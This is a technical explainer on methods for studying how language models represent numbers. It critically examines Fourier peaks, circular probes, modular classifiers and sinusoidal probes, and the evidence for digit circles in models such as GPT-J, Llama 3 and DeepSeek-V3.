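### A peak that disappears with one more number

Kantamneni and Tegmark found a prominent peak at period 2 in GPT-J when they transformed 360 numbers, but not when they transformed 361. The difference probably arose because the extra number changed the transform's frequency bins, since it can hardly have changed how GPT-J encodes parity.

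A period of 2 means a frequency of 1/2. With 360 numbers, this is exactly bin 180. With 361, it would be bin 180.5, which doesn't exist. The alternating pattern then spreads over many bins, an effect called leakage. For a pattern that alternates between +1 and −1, the amplitude left in bin 180, relative to its full value, is

|Σₙ (−1)ⁿ exp(−2πi · 180n/361)| / 361 = 1 / (361 · sin(π/722)) ≈ 2/π ≈ 0.64

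The bin nearest period 2 keeps about 64% of the amplitude, or 41% of the power. Its mirror image, bin 181, has another 41%, and the rest spreads into more distant bins. Periods 5 and 10 lose much less, because with 361 numbers they fall at positions 72.2 and 36.1, close to whole bins, and keep about 94% and 98% of their amplitude. Leakage therefore explains why period 2 was the peak at risk.

Bin 180 drifts half a cycle out of step with parity from one end of the range to the other. This would reduce the peak to 64% of its height, which doesn't fully explain why it disappeared. A peak several times as high as its surroundings should still have been visible, though a low one could vanish. If other variation dominates most coordinates, the wave's contribution to the average size |Fⱼ(ν)| is roughly proportional to its power, so the excess over the background would shrink to about 41% instead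 of 64%. The loss could also be greater if GPT-J encodes parity more strongly near both ends of the range than in the middle, because the drift puts the two ends half a cycle out of step with each other.

Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledged this sensitivity as a limitation and called the Fourier analysis preliminary. They kept period 2 because of later evidence from patching and individual neurons.

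The formula for F(ν) works at any frequency, not just at the bins, so a researcher can centre the vectors and compute F(1/2) directly for both sample sizes, 360 and 361. This amounts to comparing the average vector of the even numbers with that of the odd numbers. If the result hardly changes, the encoding is stable and the frequency grid caused the missing peak.

The alternative is to choose a sample length that is a multiple of every period of interest. Zhou and colleagues did something similar with 521 numbers. An ordinary transform of that length would have put period 2 midway between bins, but their Fourier basis used multiples of 1/520, which gave periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 their own bins. If neither option is practical, tapering the sequence smoothly towards zero at both ends reduces the loss. With the Hann window, a common taper, a wave midway between two bins keeps about 85% of the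 amplitude it would have on a bin, but the peaks are wider.

### Which encodings produce peaks at 10, 5 and 2?

Because a pattern of period 10 can contain waves at all the harmonics of 1/10, peaks at periods 10, 5 and 2 may come from three separate features or from a single code for the units digit. For 1,000 numbers, four simple encodings have the following Fourier power in the lower half of the spectrum:

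| Encoding | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 3.33 | Period 2.5 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of period 10, radius 1 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity bit, +1 or −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Units-digit lookup table, ten unit vectors at right angles | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Units digit as a value from 0 to 9 on a line | 2,618 | 724 | 382 | 276 | 250 |

The lookup table (a one-of-ten digit code) has equal power at every harmonic. To see why, group the terms of the transform by units digit. Each of the ten table vectors U[r] appears N/10 times, multiplied by a complex number of size 1. The vectors are perpendicular, so their contributions to the power simply add up:

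‖F(ℓ/10)‖² = (1/N) · (N/10)² · 10 = N/10, for ℓ = 1, …, 9

The encoding in the last row of the table is even less circular. It places 0 and 9 at opposite ends of a line but still has peaks at all five periods, the tallest at 10, so peaks at 10, 5 and 2 do not by themselves show that an encoding is circular.

The peaks' relative heights are more informative. Zhou and colleagues reported peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-2-XL's embeddings but none at 3.33, which is evidence against a plain lookup table for the units digit. A table for n mod 5 would produce equal peaks at 5 and 2.5, and a parity bit would add the one at 2, leaving only the peak at 10 to explain. When they fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on multiplication, the logits also had a peak near 3.3. A module that raises the score of every answer ending in 8, and no others, would produce all five peaks with equal power.

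Fu and colleagues prove an identity that states what these peaks measure together. If N is a multiple of T, then

‖F(1/T)‖² + ‖F(2/T)‖² + … + ‖F((T−1)/T)‖² = N × (variance of the T residue means)

The variance here is the average squared distance between each residue's mean vector and the overall mean. Total power at the harmonics of 1/10 therefore measures how far apart the mean vectors for the ten units digits are, but not how they are arranged. Vectors that encode only parity still give a positive total, because 1/2 is one of the harmonics. Adding a vector for parity to a vector for n mod 5 can produce power at every period in the table except 10 and 3.33.

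Even a single peak at period 10 can come from something flatter than a circle. Suppose that one direction in the vector space carries √2 · cos(2πn/10) and no direction carries the sine. The power at period 10 is the same 500 as for the circle, but 3 and 7 have identical positions. The complex vector F(1/10) reveals the difference, although its power doesn't. Squaring its entries without first taking their sizes gives a measure of flatness:

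|Σⱼ Fⱼ(1/10)²| / Σⱼ |Fⱼ(1/10)|²

This ratio is 0 for a perfect circle, 1 for a wave along a single direction, and between 0 and 1 for an ellipse. It requires no extra computation. A low ratio doesn't show that the units digit lies only on a circle, because the lookup table also has a ratio of 0 at this frequency. Its ten perpendicular vectors form four circles of equal radius, with periods 10, 5, 3.33 and 2.5, plus a parity coordinate. To distinguish a single circle from a lookup table, the researcher needs both the ratio and the power at the other harmonics.

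The tens digit creates a similar problem at period 100. The spectrum of a lookup table for it has peaks at periods 100, 50, 33.3 and so on, and the second peak has about 90% of the power of the first. But if the tens digits lie on a circle, the spectrum is almost the same as that of a smooth circle of period 100. The largest additional peak, at period 11.1, has only 1.3% of the main peak's power, so ordinary variation in the embeddings could easily hide it.

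### Slow trends that look like long periods

The transform describes everything as a sum of waves, including patterns that never repeat. A straight line over N numbers has power

‖F(k/N)‖² = N·s² / (4 sin²(πk/N))

where s is the distance between consecutive numbers. For slow waves, this falls roughly as 1/k². Over the numbers 0 to 99, a line has 61% of its variance at period 100 and 15% at period 50, counting the mirrored bins.

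Dividing the power in each Fourier bin by the median doesn't correct for a linear trend. Most bins are at short periods, where a line has little power, so the median is low. For a perfectly straight line over 1,000 numbers, the power at period 100 is about 500 times the median. Other variation in real embeddings raises the median, but long periods still tend to stand out. A Fourier peak should therefore be higher than its neighbouring bins as well as the median. A straight line produces no such peak, because its power declines steadily from long periods to short ones.

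Period 100 in GPT-J is doubtful because a linear trend could produce some of the magnitude near it. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose this period partly for its large magnitude, but a Fourier transform over 360 numbers has no bin at period 100. The nearest bins are 3 and 4, at periods 120 and 90, and they contain about 7% and 4% of the variance of a straight line.

The sharp break at 100 adds power at the lowest frequencies. A pure step, with one constant vector below 100 and another above, would have 59% of its variance at period 360 and 24% at period 180, but only 3% at 120 and less than 1% at 90. So in this sample, the break is a poor explanation for power near period 100, and the line is a better one.

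Their fitted curve has a related problem. Its components were mostly perpendicular, but the sine of period 100 had a direction similar to that of the linear term. A line and a sine wave along the same direction make a bent line, not part of a circle. The sine and the number also have a correlation of −0.78 over 0 to 99, so a fit can't separate them cleanly.

The same difficulty arises in the outputs. When Kantamneni and Tegmark Fourier-transformed the contributions of GPT-J's neurons to the scores for the numbers 0 to 198, a period of 200 was surprisingly common. They suggested that it might separate the numbers below 100 from those above. A single step halfway along the range would be enough to do that, and such a step has 81% of its variance in the lowest frequency bin. If a pattern completes one cycle or less in the sample, the sample provides no evidence that it repeats.

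Changing the sample length is a quick way to tell a periodic signal from a linear trend. The strongest Fourier component of a linear trend is always in bin 1, so its period equals the sample length, which gives periods of 100, 200 and 300 for samples of 100, 200 and 300 numbers. If the signal really has a period of 100, the measured period stays at 100 and the peak moves from bin 1 to bin 2 to bin 3.

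To remove slow variation before the transform, the researcher detrends each coordinate by fitting a line and subtracting it. For GPT-J, fitting one line to numbers below 100 and another from 100 upwards also removes the break at 100. If the model compresses large numbers, a straight line leaves some curvature, so a smooth curve is a better choice.

Detrending can remove part of a real wave. Subtracting the best-fit line removes 61% of the variance of a sine that completes one cycle over the range, but only 0.6% for one that completes ten. A test for period 100 therefore needs a range of many hundreds. In Llama 3, the numbers 100 to 999 work well because they all have three digits and periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 fall exactly on bins.

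Surrogate spectra show how much power to expect without a period. The smooth surrogate vectors described for PCA will serve here too. Once a researcher has generated many sets of them, three steps remain:

1. Detrend and transform each set exactly as for the real vectors.
2. For each frequency, divide the power by the average over a few neighbouring bins on both sides.
3. Compare the real ratio with the surrogate ratios. If the search covered many frequencies, use the largest ratio from each surrogate.

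Shuffling the numbers is no substitute because, as with PCA, a straight line also passes the test. For the numbers 0 to 99, a line has about 30 times as much power at period 100 as the shuffled numbers have on average.

Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 are much safer to interpret than a peak at period 100, because trends have little power at short periods and the sample contains dozens of cycles of each. A peak at period 100 could come from a code for the tens digit, even if it stands out from the surrogates and stays at the same period when the sample length changes.

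## Circular probes for individual digits

A circular probe predicts a digit from the vector of a single number, whereas a Fourier transform needs the vectors of many numbers at once. The probe therefore tests whether digits can be decoded as well as whether a periodic pattern is present. Levy and Geva trained a circular probe for every digit place and concluded that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent each digit on its own circle. Their evidence that the digits can be decoded is strong, but the circles are harder to establish because a circular probe can produce one from digit vectors that have no circular order.

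### Errors that follow the digits

Levy and Geva started by examining models' mistakes in addition. They tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with answers below 1,000, and most of the wrong answers differed from the correct answer by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, they describe 633 or 823 as more likely errors than 831 or 834. Llama 3 8B outputs each of these answers as a single token, so the mistakes can't come from writing the digits one by one.

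For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors were in a single digit. This is weak evidence by itself against a plain number line, since an answer that is off by 1 also differs in only one digit nine times out of ten. The stronger evidence is that the wrong digit was often not the units digit. GPT-4o made the same kind of error once the sums were long enough for it to make mistakes.

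They also asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger, using pairs below 1,000 that differed in only one digit. The model got 6% of the pairs wrong when the units digit differed, 3% when the tens digit differed, and 8% when the hundreds digit differed. If the model compared numbers by their positions on a number line, the pairs with different units digits should have been the hardest, because they are at most 9 apart.

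These errors suggest that the units digit has some separate representation, but they don't show that every digit does. A model with an exact circle of period 10 and only a rough estimate of size would also be off by multiples of 10. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, report figures for Gemma 2 2B that fit this alternative about as well. The model made 3,329 errors in 319,972 additions of three-digit numbers, and 84% of the wrong answers had the right units digit. About two-thirds were wrong in both the hundreds and the tens, which would be unexpected if the model misread digits one at a time.

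### From a hidden vector to a digit

The circular probe comes from Engels and colleagues, who used it for weekdays and months. For digit i of a number x in base b, Levy and Geva fitted a matrix P with two rows by least squares:

P = the P′ that minimises Σ ‖P′h − circle(xᵢ)‖²

Here circle is the circle map with period b, h is the residual stream at the number's last token, and the sum runs over the training numbers. To decode a digit, they took the angle of the point Ph and converted it back:

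digit = (b/2π) · atan2(Ph)

Here, atan2 gives the angle of a point in the plane, between 0 and 2π. The formula's result is rounded to the nearest whole digit, so in base 10 the angle can be off by up to 18° without changing the digit. For the number 375, the probes for the hundreds, tens and units should give 108°, 252° and 180°. If the tens probe gives 245°, the formula yields 6.8, which rounds to 7.

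The data were the numbers up to 2000, each given to the model on its own. For each base, 1,800 randomly chosen numbers were used for training and the other 200 for testing. The vectors in both models have 4,096 coordinates, so a linear map has more free weights per output than there are training numbers and can usually fit any set of labels exactly. Only accuracy on the 200 held-out numbers is therefore meaningful. Engels and colleagues reduced overfitting by training their probes on the first five principal components.

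Circular probes do not always generalize to held-out numbers. Fu and colleagues trained circular probes for the units digit on the token embeddings of two models that had learned only addition. Test accuracy was 84% for the model trained on nine-digit addition, but 11% for the model trained on three-digit addition, where guessing gives 10%.

### Base 10 against other bases

Levy and Geva counted a number as correct only if the probes got all its digits right. Averaged over layers 3 and up, accuracy in base 10 was 91% for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. In the best layer, it was 96% and 100%, respectively. Accuracy in most other bases stayed below 20%.

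This scoring puts smaller bases at a disadvantage because they need more digits to write the same number, and one wrong digit makes the whole prediction wrong. The number 2000, for example, has 11 digits in base 2 but 4 in base 10. The last column below gives the accuracy per digit that would produce the Llama 3 8B score if all digits were equally hard and their errors independent. It is only a rough guide, because leading digits take fewer values and are easier to predict.

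| Base | Digits in 2000 | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Implied accuracy per digit (Llama 3 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 16% | 13% | 85% |
| 4 | 6 | 16% | 13% | 74% |
| 5 | 5 | 67% | 72% | 92% |
| 7 | 4 | 8% | 5% | 53% |
| 9 | 4 | 7% | 8% | 51% |
| 10 | 4 | 91% | 92% | 98% |
| 11 | 4 | 8% | 12% | 53% |

The low score in base 2 still reflects a fair amount of information about the binary digits, since 16% is some 300 times better than the roughly 1 in 2,000 chance of guessing a whole number correctly. Base 10 is more fairly compared with bases 7, 9 and 11, which need the same number of digits. It scores much higher than all three, so the number of digits doesn't explain its advantage.

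Base 5 is the exception. The last base-5 digit depends only on the decimal units digit, but the next one depends on both the tens and the units. For example, it is 1 for 32 and 2 for 37, though both have the tens digit 3. If the model's vectors were just a sum of separate parts for the units, tens, hundreds and thousands, whether lookup tables or circles, the best linear probe would place all the numbers from 30 to 39 exactly halfway between 1 and 2 for this digit, and would be right about half the time. Yet the probes got all five digits right in 67% and 72% of cases, and in 98% in Mistral 7B's best layer. Both models must therefore encode something beyond the separate decimal digits. A smooth circle of period 25 would be enough to recover this digit.

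The base-2000 probes were meant to test whether the model encodes a number's value directly. They got fewer than 1% of numbers right, and Levy and Geva concluded that a direct circular representation of the value is too inaccurate for arithmetic. But neighbouring numbers are only 0.18° apart on this circle, so the predicted angle must be within 0.09° of the target to give the right number. A code that was accurate to 1% would nearly always give the wrong one.

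A circular probe would also fail on a perfect number line. If h = c + n·v, then Ph = Pc + n·Pv, which is a straight line in the plane. A straight line covers less than 180° as seen from the origin, so the probe cannot reach about half the targets on the circle. The failure in base 2000 is therefore very weak evidence against a value code. The sine-wave probes of Štefánik and colleagues did recover exact values, and *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports the same.

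Models can also encode a number's value alongside its digits. Cacioli found clear digit structure in the distances between number vectors, but the logarithm of the number explained 55–63% of the variance in those distances, compared with 8–15% for the number of digits. Levy and Geva allow for this, noting that the models may have several redundant representations.

Probes trained on Llama 3 8B's vectors for numerals also correctly decoded 35 of the 51 number words from "zero" to "fifty" (68.6%) at the best layer. This is a good sign that the probes picked up something more general than the quirks of particular number tokens. However, this test is easier than the main one because the hundreds and thousands digits are always zero.

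### Circular probes against other probes

Sun and colleagues compared four kinds of probe on the same residual-stream vectors, taken from an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B at the equals sign of additions such as 327 + 471. Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time, so they probed only for the hundreds digit, which comes first. They used 800 additions, balanced between right and wrong answers, and trained the probes on 70% of them.

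The circular probe multiplied an angle by 10/2π, much as in the method above. A linear probe predicted the digit as a single number, w·h + b, and rounded it. Logistic regression computed a weighted sum of the coordinates for each digit and chose the digit with the highest sum, and an MLP did the same after a layer of 512 hidden units. In the last few layers, the circular, logistic and MLP probes all predicted the digit that Gemma was about to write with about 92% accuracy. The linear probe did badly at every layer.

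Sun and colleagues took the circular probe's success as support for a circular encoding because the probe has far fewer weights than the logistic and MLP probes. A simple example partly supports this argument. Suppose ten digits have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and every coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The best ten-way classifier would be right 99.8% of the time, but a circular probe fitted by least squares would be right only 51% of the time, because it projects the noise from ten directions onto two. If the digits lay on a circle of radius 1, both would be right 88% of the time. So when noise limits accuracy, a circular probe can be about as accurate as a ten-way classifier only if the digits are arranged roughly in a circle.

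But noise may not have been the limit here. Many of the additions were ones that Gemma got wrong, and a shared set of ambiguous cases would hold all three probes to the same 92%. When the probes had to work in ordinary text, the circular probe fell behind:

| Predicting the digit Gemma writes | Circular | Logistic | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain additions | about 92% | about 92% | about 92% |
| Equations within worked solutions to word problems | about 85% | about 92% | about 92% |
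| Free-form solutions (probes trained on plain additions) | 66% | 87% | 85% |

A code with more than two dimensions would produce this pattern as noise increases. Another possible cause is a shift of the whole circle. Gupta and colleagues found that the preceding text moves the vectors for all seven weekdays together, while their arrangement stays much the same. A circular probe measures angles from a fixed origin, so such a shift changes its predictions.

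The experiment also couldn't test whether the circle closes. The sum of two three-digit numbers is at least 200, so the hundreds digit was never 0 or 1. The remaining digits, 2 to 9, span only the arc from 72° to 324°, which an open arch could also fit. Training also penalised the numerical difference between prediction and digit, so an output of 9.9 for the digit 0 would have counted as a large error even though 9.9 and 0 are close together on the circle.

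Sun and colleagues were mainly interested in detecting errors. Probes trained to predict the true hundreds digit also reached over 90% accuracy, even though the set included many wrong answers. The probes were probably not doing the addition themselves, because MLP probes could recover the digits of the two addends at layer 5 with 88–100% accuracy, but the digit of the sum became readable only in much later layers.

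When the probe for the true digit and the probe for Gemma's own digit disagree, Gemma has probably made a mistake. Most error detectors of this general kind were over 90% accurate on plain additions, where always giving the same verdict would score 50%. Detectors trained on these additions were about 85% accurate on the worked solutions. When Gemma had to redo the steps that the best detector flagged, it corrected up to 11.8% of its mistakes (21 of 178), and the most successful prompts left all 22 correctly solved steps unchanged. These methods require only that the digits can be decoded, regardless of how they are arranged.

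### Circles that the probe creates

The units-digit lookup table with ten perpendicular unit vectors U[0] to U[9] has no circular order. But consider the matrix

P = Σᵣ circle(r) · U[r]ᵀ

Multiplying P by U[7] removes every term except the one for 7, so P·U[7] = circle(7). The same holds for every other digit, so all ten land exactly on the circle in the right order, and the probe scores 100% on unseen numbers. In a real model, noise and the other digits make the fit less exact, but a high score still doesn't show whether the model encodes the digits as a circle or as a table.

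The same problem affects the smaller probes of Engels and colleagues. Seven perpendicular weekday vectors have six components of equal variance, and five components chosen arbitrarily retain, on average, five-sixths of the variance of any circle drawn through the vectors.

A simple control is to scramble the digits on the target circle. Ten digits can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 orders, not counting rotations and reflections. A probe that acts as a lookup table can learn any of these orders equally well. If the digits lie on a single circle, however, the ordered probe should do much better than the scrambled ones, because a linear map can only stretch the circle into an ellipse, flatten it or flip it over, and none of these moves 7 from its place between 6 and 8.

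A researcher can also distinguish a circle from a one-of-several code without a probe, by comparing the average vectors for the ten digits. Engels and colleagues classify a one-of-several code as a "mixture" of simpler features rather than a true multi-dimensional feature. In such a code, each digit has a direction along which the other nine all have the same position, whereas on a circle at most two digits can share a position along any direction. The comparison has to use the full space of the ten averages because both codes look like a circle in the probe's own plane.

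The third option is to reverse the probe and predict the model's vector from a property such as the units digit. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls this an encoding probe, as opposed to the usual decoding probe, and notes that neuroscientists have long used both. A researcher could predict the hidden vectors of unseen numbers first from the two circle coordinates of the units digit, then from ten separate vectors, one for each digit value. If the second prediction is clearly better, the model's encoding of the units digit has more structure than a circle.

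Levy and Geva offer two other kinds of evidence for circles. They intervene to move a digit to the opposite side of its circle, and they plot the first two principal components in layer 2 of Llama 3 8B, where the numbers 0 to 99 form one half-circle and the larger numbers form another. The plot is poor evidence that the tens or hundreds digits lie on a closed circle, because a half-circle is the arch that PCA produces from a smooth line.

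### Leaving one digit out

The most direct way to test for a circle is to hide one digit from the probe during training. It appears that nobody has published this test for digits, so it remains a proposal. For the units digit it would run as follows:

1. Remove every number that ends in 7 from the training set.
2. Fit the circular probe to numbers with the other nine endings.
3. Apply it to the numbers that end in 7 and average the resulting points. Record the angle of the average and its distance from the centre.
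4. Repeat this for each of the other digits.

If the digits lie on a circle, nine of them are more than enough to determine its plane, so the numbers ending in 7 should land at 252°, halfway between 6 at 216° and 8 at 288°, and as far from the centre as the other digits. With a lookup table, the probe learns nothing about U[7] because no training number contains it, so its prediction is the average target of the other nine digits. This point is a ninth of the way from the centre to the circle, at 72°, directly opposite the correct position for 7.

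Real encodings could lie between these extremes. Let pₖ be the Fourier power of the digit vectors at frequency k/10. If the probe fits the nine training digits exactly with the smallest possible weights, and the vectors share a large constant part, the missing digit falls short of its place on the circle by this fraction of the radius:

shortfall = (10/p₁) / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p₉)

Suppose that p₁ and its mirror image p₉ are m times as large as the other seven. The shortfall is then 10/(7m + 2), which gives these positions for the digit 7:

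| Encoding of the units digit | Angle | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| Circle only | 252° | 1 |
| Circle with 10 times the power of each other harmonic | 252° | 0.86 |
| Circle with 4 times the power | 252° | 0.67 |
| Lookup table (equal power) | 72° | 0.11 |

The distance from the centre matters as much as the angle, because a decoder that uses only the angle would assign a definite digit even to the point near the centre. Noise shrinks all the distances, so the comparison should be with unseen numbers that end in the other nine digits.

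A clear failure on this test would rule out a plain circle, but passing wouldn't show that the encoding contains only a circle. If even one harmonic is missing, its 1/pₖ is infinite and the shortfall is zero, because the other nine digits then determine the tenth. GPT-2-XL's embeddings had no peak at period 3.33, so they might pass despite their peaks at other harmonics.

A circular probe can also recover digits from a smooth number line that doesn't encode them separately. With thousands of coordinates, the probe can interpolate between neighbouring numbers. If similarity fades with distance, the prediction for 37 is roughly the average of the targets for 36 and 38, which lies at the correct angle of 252° and 81% of the way from the centre to the circle. Interpolation was also possible in Levy and Geva's random split, where about four in five of the held-out numbers had both neighbours in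 the training set. But it would work about as well for digits in base 9 or base 11 as in base 10, and scores in those bases were low, so it is an unlikely explanation of their results.

The leave-one-out test needs the same control, which is to leave out one remainder modulo 9 or 11 and check that it doesn't land in its correct position on the circle. Testing the missing digit on a distant range would also help, for instance by training on numbers from 100 to 599 and testing on numbers from 700 to 999.

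The closest published work studies the space between weekday representations. When Gupta and colleagues moved Llama 3.1 8B's early-layer vectors steadily around the weekday circle, the output changed in seven steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved the vector inwards along the direction of one of the days, rather than to a point between the two. For an even split, the vector was 21–27% closer to the centre than for a definite day.

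Ten separate digit states in a regular ring would pass the leave-one-out test, so a pass would be evidence about how the digits are arranged, not about the points between them. The test should use numbers stated in the prompt, because uncertainty about a computed answer could pull the points for its digits towards the centre.

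## Modular classifiers and sinusoidal probes

A circular probe recovers a digit only if a linear map can put the digit's ten values on a circle. A modular probe is a linear classifier that sorts numbers by residue, so it requires less of the encoding's shape. A sinusoidal probe identifies the exact number by comparing the number's vector with sine and cosine features of every candidate. Modular and sinusoidal probes have both scored very well on held-out numbers, but they would also succeed on encodings that contain no circle.

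### Sorting numbers by residue

A modular probe for period T is logistic regression with T classes. It computes a score for each residue r and predicts the residue with the highest score:

score(r) = w(r) · e(n) + b(r)

For T = 10, training has to find ten weight vectors, w(0) to w(9), and ten constants. Adding the same vector to all ten weight vectors changes no prediction, so only nine independent directions matter, or T − 1 in general. A circular probe has two. At T = 10 and without noise, the two probes would give these results:

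| Encoding | Modular probe | Circular probe |
|---|---|---|
| Units digit on a circle | succeeds | succeeds |
| Units-digit lookup table | succeeds | succeeds |
| Units digit as a value from 0 to 9 on a line | succeeds | fails |
| Plain number line, 0 to 999 | fails | fails |

A ten-way linear classifier can divide a line into at most ten intervals, which is enough to separate ten digit values in a row but not residues that repeat every ten numbers. A high score therefore means that the residue is linearly decodable, but it does not establish how the residues are arranged. At T = 3, the probes have the same number of dimensions, and a circle is equivalent to a lookup table because three equally spaced points form an equilateral triangle in both cases.

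Accuracies for different periods aren't comparable, because guessing is right half the time for mod 2 but a tenth of the time for mod 10. Fu and colleagues therefore report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

An accuracy of 55% gives a kappa of 0.5 for mod 10 but only 0.1 for mod 2.

Kappa corrects for guessing but not for partial information. A probe that could only tell odd from even would get half of the residues mod 4 right, for a kappa of 33%. Similarly, knowing only the residue mod 3 gives a kappa of 25% at mod 9, and knowing only the residue mod 5 gives 44% at mod 10. Fu and colleagues describe a kappa of 34.9% at mod 4 as nontrivial for a 300-million-parameter transformer they trained on ordinary text, but parity, for which the same model scored 96.1%, is enough to explain it.

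### Eight pretrained models

Fu and colleagues trained linear modular probes on the token embeddings of eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. They used every number below 1,000 that had its own token, and tested each probe on numbers held out of its training. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba are recurrent networks, and the other models are transformers. For periods 2, 5 and 10, kappa was at least 98.4% in every model. The other periods gave more varied results (kappa in %):

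| Model | mod 4 | mod 8 | mod 3 | mod 9 | mod 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.5 | 36.9 | −3.5 | −6.9 | −9.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 77.6 | 32.0 | −10.4 | −8.7 | −12.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 95.7 | 29.9 | 34.3 | −2.9 | −7.1 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 96.8 | 49.5 | 99.4 | 30.6 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98.8 | 53.6 | 73.7 | −1.1 | −10.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 84.0 | 41.4 | 48.5 | 3.3 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.0 | 54.5 | 99.8 | 10.5 | −10.2 |
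| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.4 | 95.4 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 84.4 |

Some of the negative scores are too low to be due to chance. GPT-2 XL's score of −12.8 at mod 7 corresponds to an accuracy of about 3%, while guessing would give 14%. This is probably because the numbers with the most similar embeddings differ by 1, 10 or 100, none of which is a multiple of 7. A probe that gives a held-out number the same residue as its nearest neighbours will therefore be wrong nearly every time. The same explanation applies to mod 3 and mod 9.

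A low kappa is only weak evidence that the information is missing. Llama 3 8B scored 99.8% at mod 3, which should be enough for 25% at mod 9, but its mod 9 probe reached only 10.5%. The nine-way probe didn't make full use of the information that was there, perhaps because it had only about 100 training numbers per class.

### Periods that don't come from base 10

Residues mod 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the units digit. The residue mod 4 also depends on the tens digit (32 is a multiple of 4 and 42 isn't), so even GPT-2's embeddings encode more than the units digit and a rough size. Periods 4 and 8 could still come from decimal notation, because 4 divides 100 and 8 divides 1,000. Periods 3, 7 and 9 couldn't, because they divide no power of ten. The probes found period 3 in Mamba 2.8B and Llama 3 8B, and all three periods in DeepSeek-V3, so these models encode more than the periods of decimal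 notation. DeepSeek-V3's kappa of 84.4% at mod 7 means the probe was right for about 87% of numbers.

Separate codes for the decimal digits can't explain this result, just as they can't explain the base-5 digits in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. With such codes, a linear score for "remainder 2 when divided by 7" is a sum of three terms, one per digit. But the numbers ending in 7 are spread almost evenly over the seven remainders, and so are the numbers with any other units, tens or hundreds digit. No single digit helps much in predicting the remainder, and adding the three terms doesn't either. DeepSeek-V3's embeddings must contain something that depends on the digits jointly.

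This also means that the lack of a conspicuous peak in a Fourier plot doesn't rule out a period, which can still be present and decodable. The identity that links Fourier power to the means of the residue classes holds closely enough here that a linear probe can succeed at mod 7 only if the embeddings have some power at periods 7, 3.5 and 2.33. DeepSeek-V3's conspicuous peaks are still at periods 2, 5 and 10.

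The origin of period 7 is less clear. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on six-digit addition, the periods depended on the base. Probes were perfect for mod 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and for mod 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes performed at chance. Fu and colleagues attribute this to 16 having no factors that are coprime to each other, so a mod 16 sum doesn't split into independent smaller ones. This doesn't explain period 7 in a model trained mostly on decimal numbers. The model may have learned it from text about divisibility, factorization or weeks, but that is a guess.

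Model size doesn't fully explain the scores either. Mamba 2.8B has far better mod 3 scores than the larger Falcon-Mamba 7B. DeepSeek-V3 is the only model in the comparison with more than 8 billion parameters, so the effect of its size can't be separated from the effects of its data and architecture.

### Numbers longer than one token

Fu and colleagues also probed numbers up to 999,999, most of which take two or three tokens. For seven of the models, leaving out DeepSeek-V3, they used the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer. Kappa was at least 97.7% for mod 2, 5 and 10, at least 96.3% for mod 100, and between 88.4% and 99.0% for mod 1,000. For mod 7, it was between −1.8% and 2.7%.

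They describe this as a harder test, because the last token doesn't determine the whole number and the model has to carry information from one token to the next. But the last token always determines the units digit, and with it the residues mod 2, 5 and 10. In the Llama 3 models it usually determines far more, because their tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left. For example, 123456 becomes 123 and 456, and the second token determines the residue mod 1,000. If the numbers were sampled evenly, 90% of them had six digits, so a probe that used only the last token could have scored about 90%. The three Llama models scored 88.4%, 92.1% and 92.1%.

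GPT-2's 98.1% result is better evidence that information moves between tokens, because its irregular tokenizer can leave fewer than three digits in a number's last token. Of the periods tested, 7 is the only one for which the remainder generally depends on all of a number's digits, and all seven models failed on it.

### Identifying the exact number

If we know only the residues of a number below 1,000 mod 2, 5 and 10, it could still be any of 100 numbers. Testing whether embeddings determine the number itself requires a probe that chooses among all 1,000, and an ordinary classifier can't do this for held-out numbers. A model has only one embedding for 37, so if that embedding is in the test set, the class "37" has no training examples.

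Kadlčík and colleagues solved this problem in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* by describing each candidate with fixed features. Their sinusoidal probe works in four steps:

1. Multiply the embedding x by a learned matrix W_in, which reduces it to 100 coordinates.
2. For each candidate i from 0 to 999, compute the values of a fixed set of sine and cosine waves at i. This gives a list s(i).
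3. Multiply s(i) by a second learned matrix, W_out, to get a template with 100 coordinates.
4. Score each candidate by the dot product of its template and the reduced embedding, and choose the highest:

score(i) = (W_out s(i)) · (W_in x)

Because the waves are fixed, the probe has a template for 37 even if it was trained only on other numbers.

A small example shows why this can work. Suppose that the embedding of n contains circles of periods 10 and 100, and that the two matrices pick out those circles. Since cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b), the score becomes

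score(i) = cos 2π(n − i)/10 + cos 2π(n − i)/100

For n = 37, the candidate 37 scores 2. Both 38 and 47 score about 1.81, because 38 loses 0.19 on the short wave and 47 loses 0.19 on the long one. The candidate 137 also scores 2, so the probe would need a longer wave to separate it from 37. The actual basis has many more waves, and in the published formula their frequencies grow exponentially from one wave to the next, so the basis does not single out periods 2, 5 and 10.

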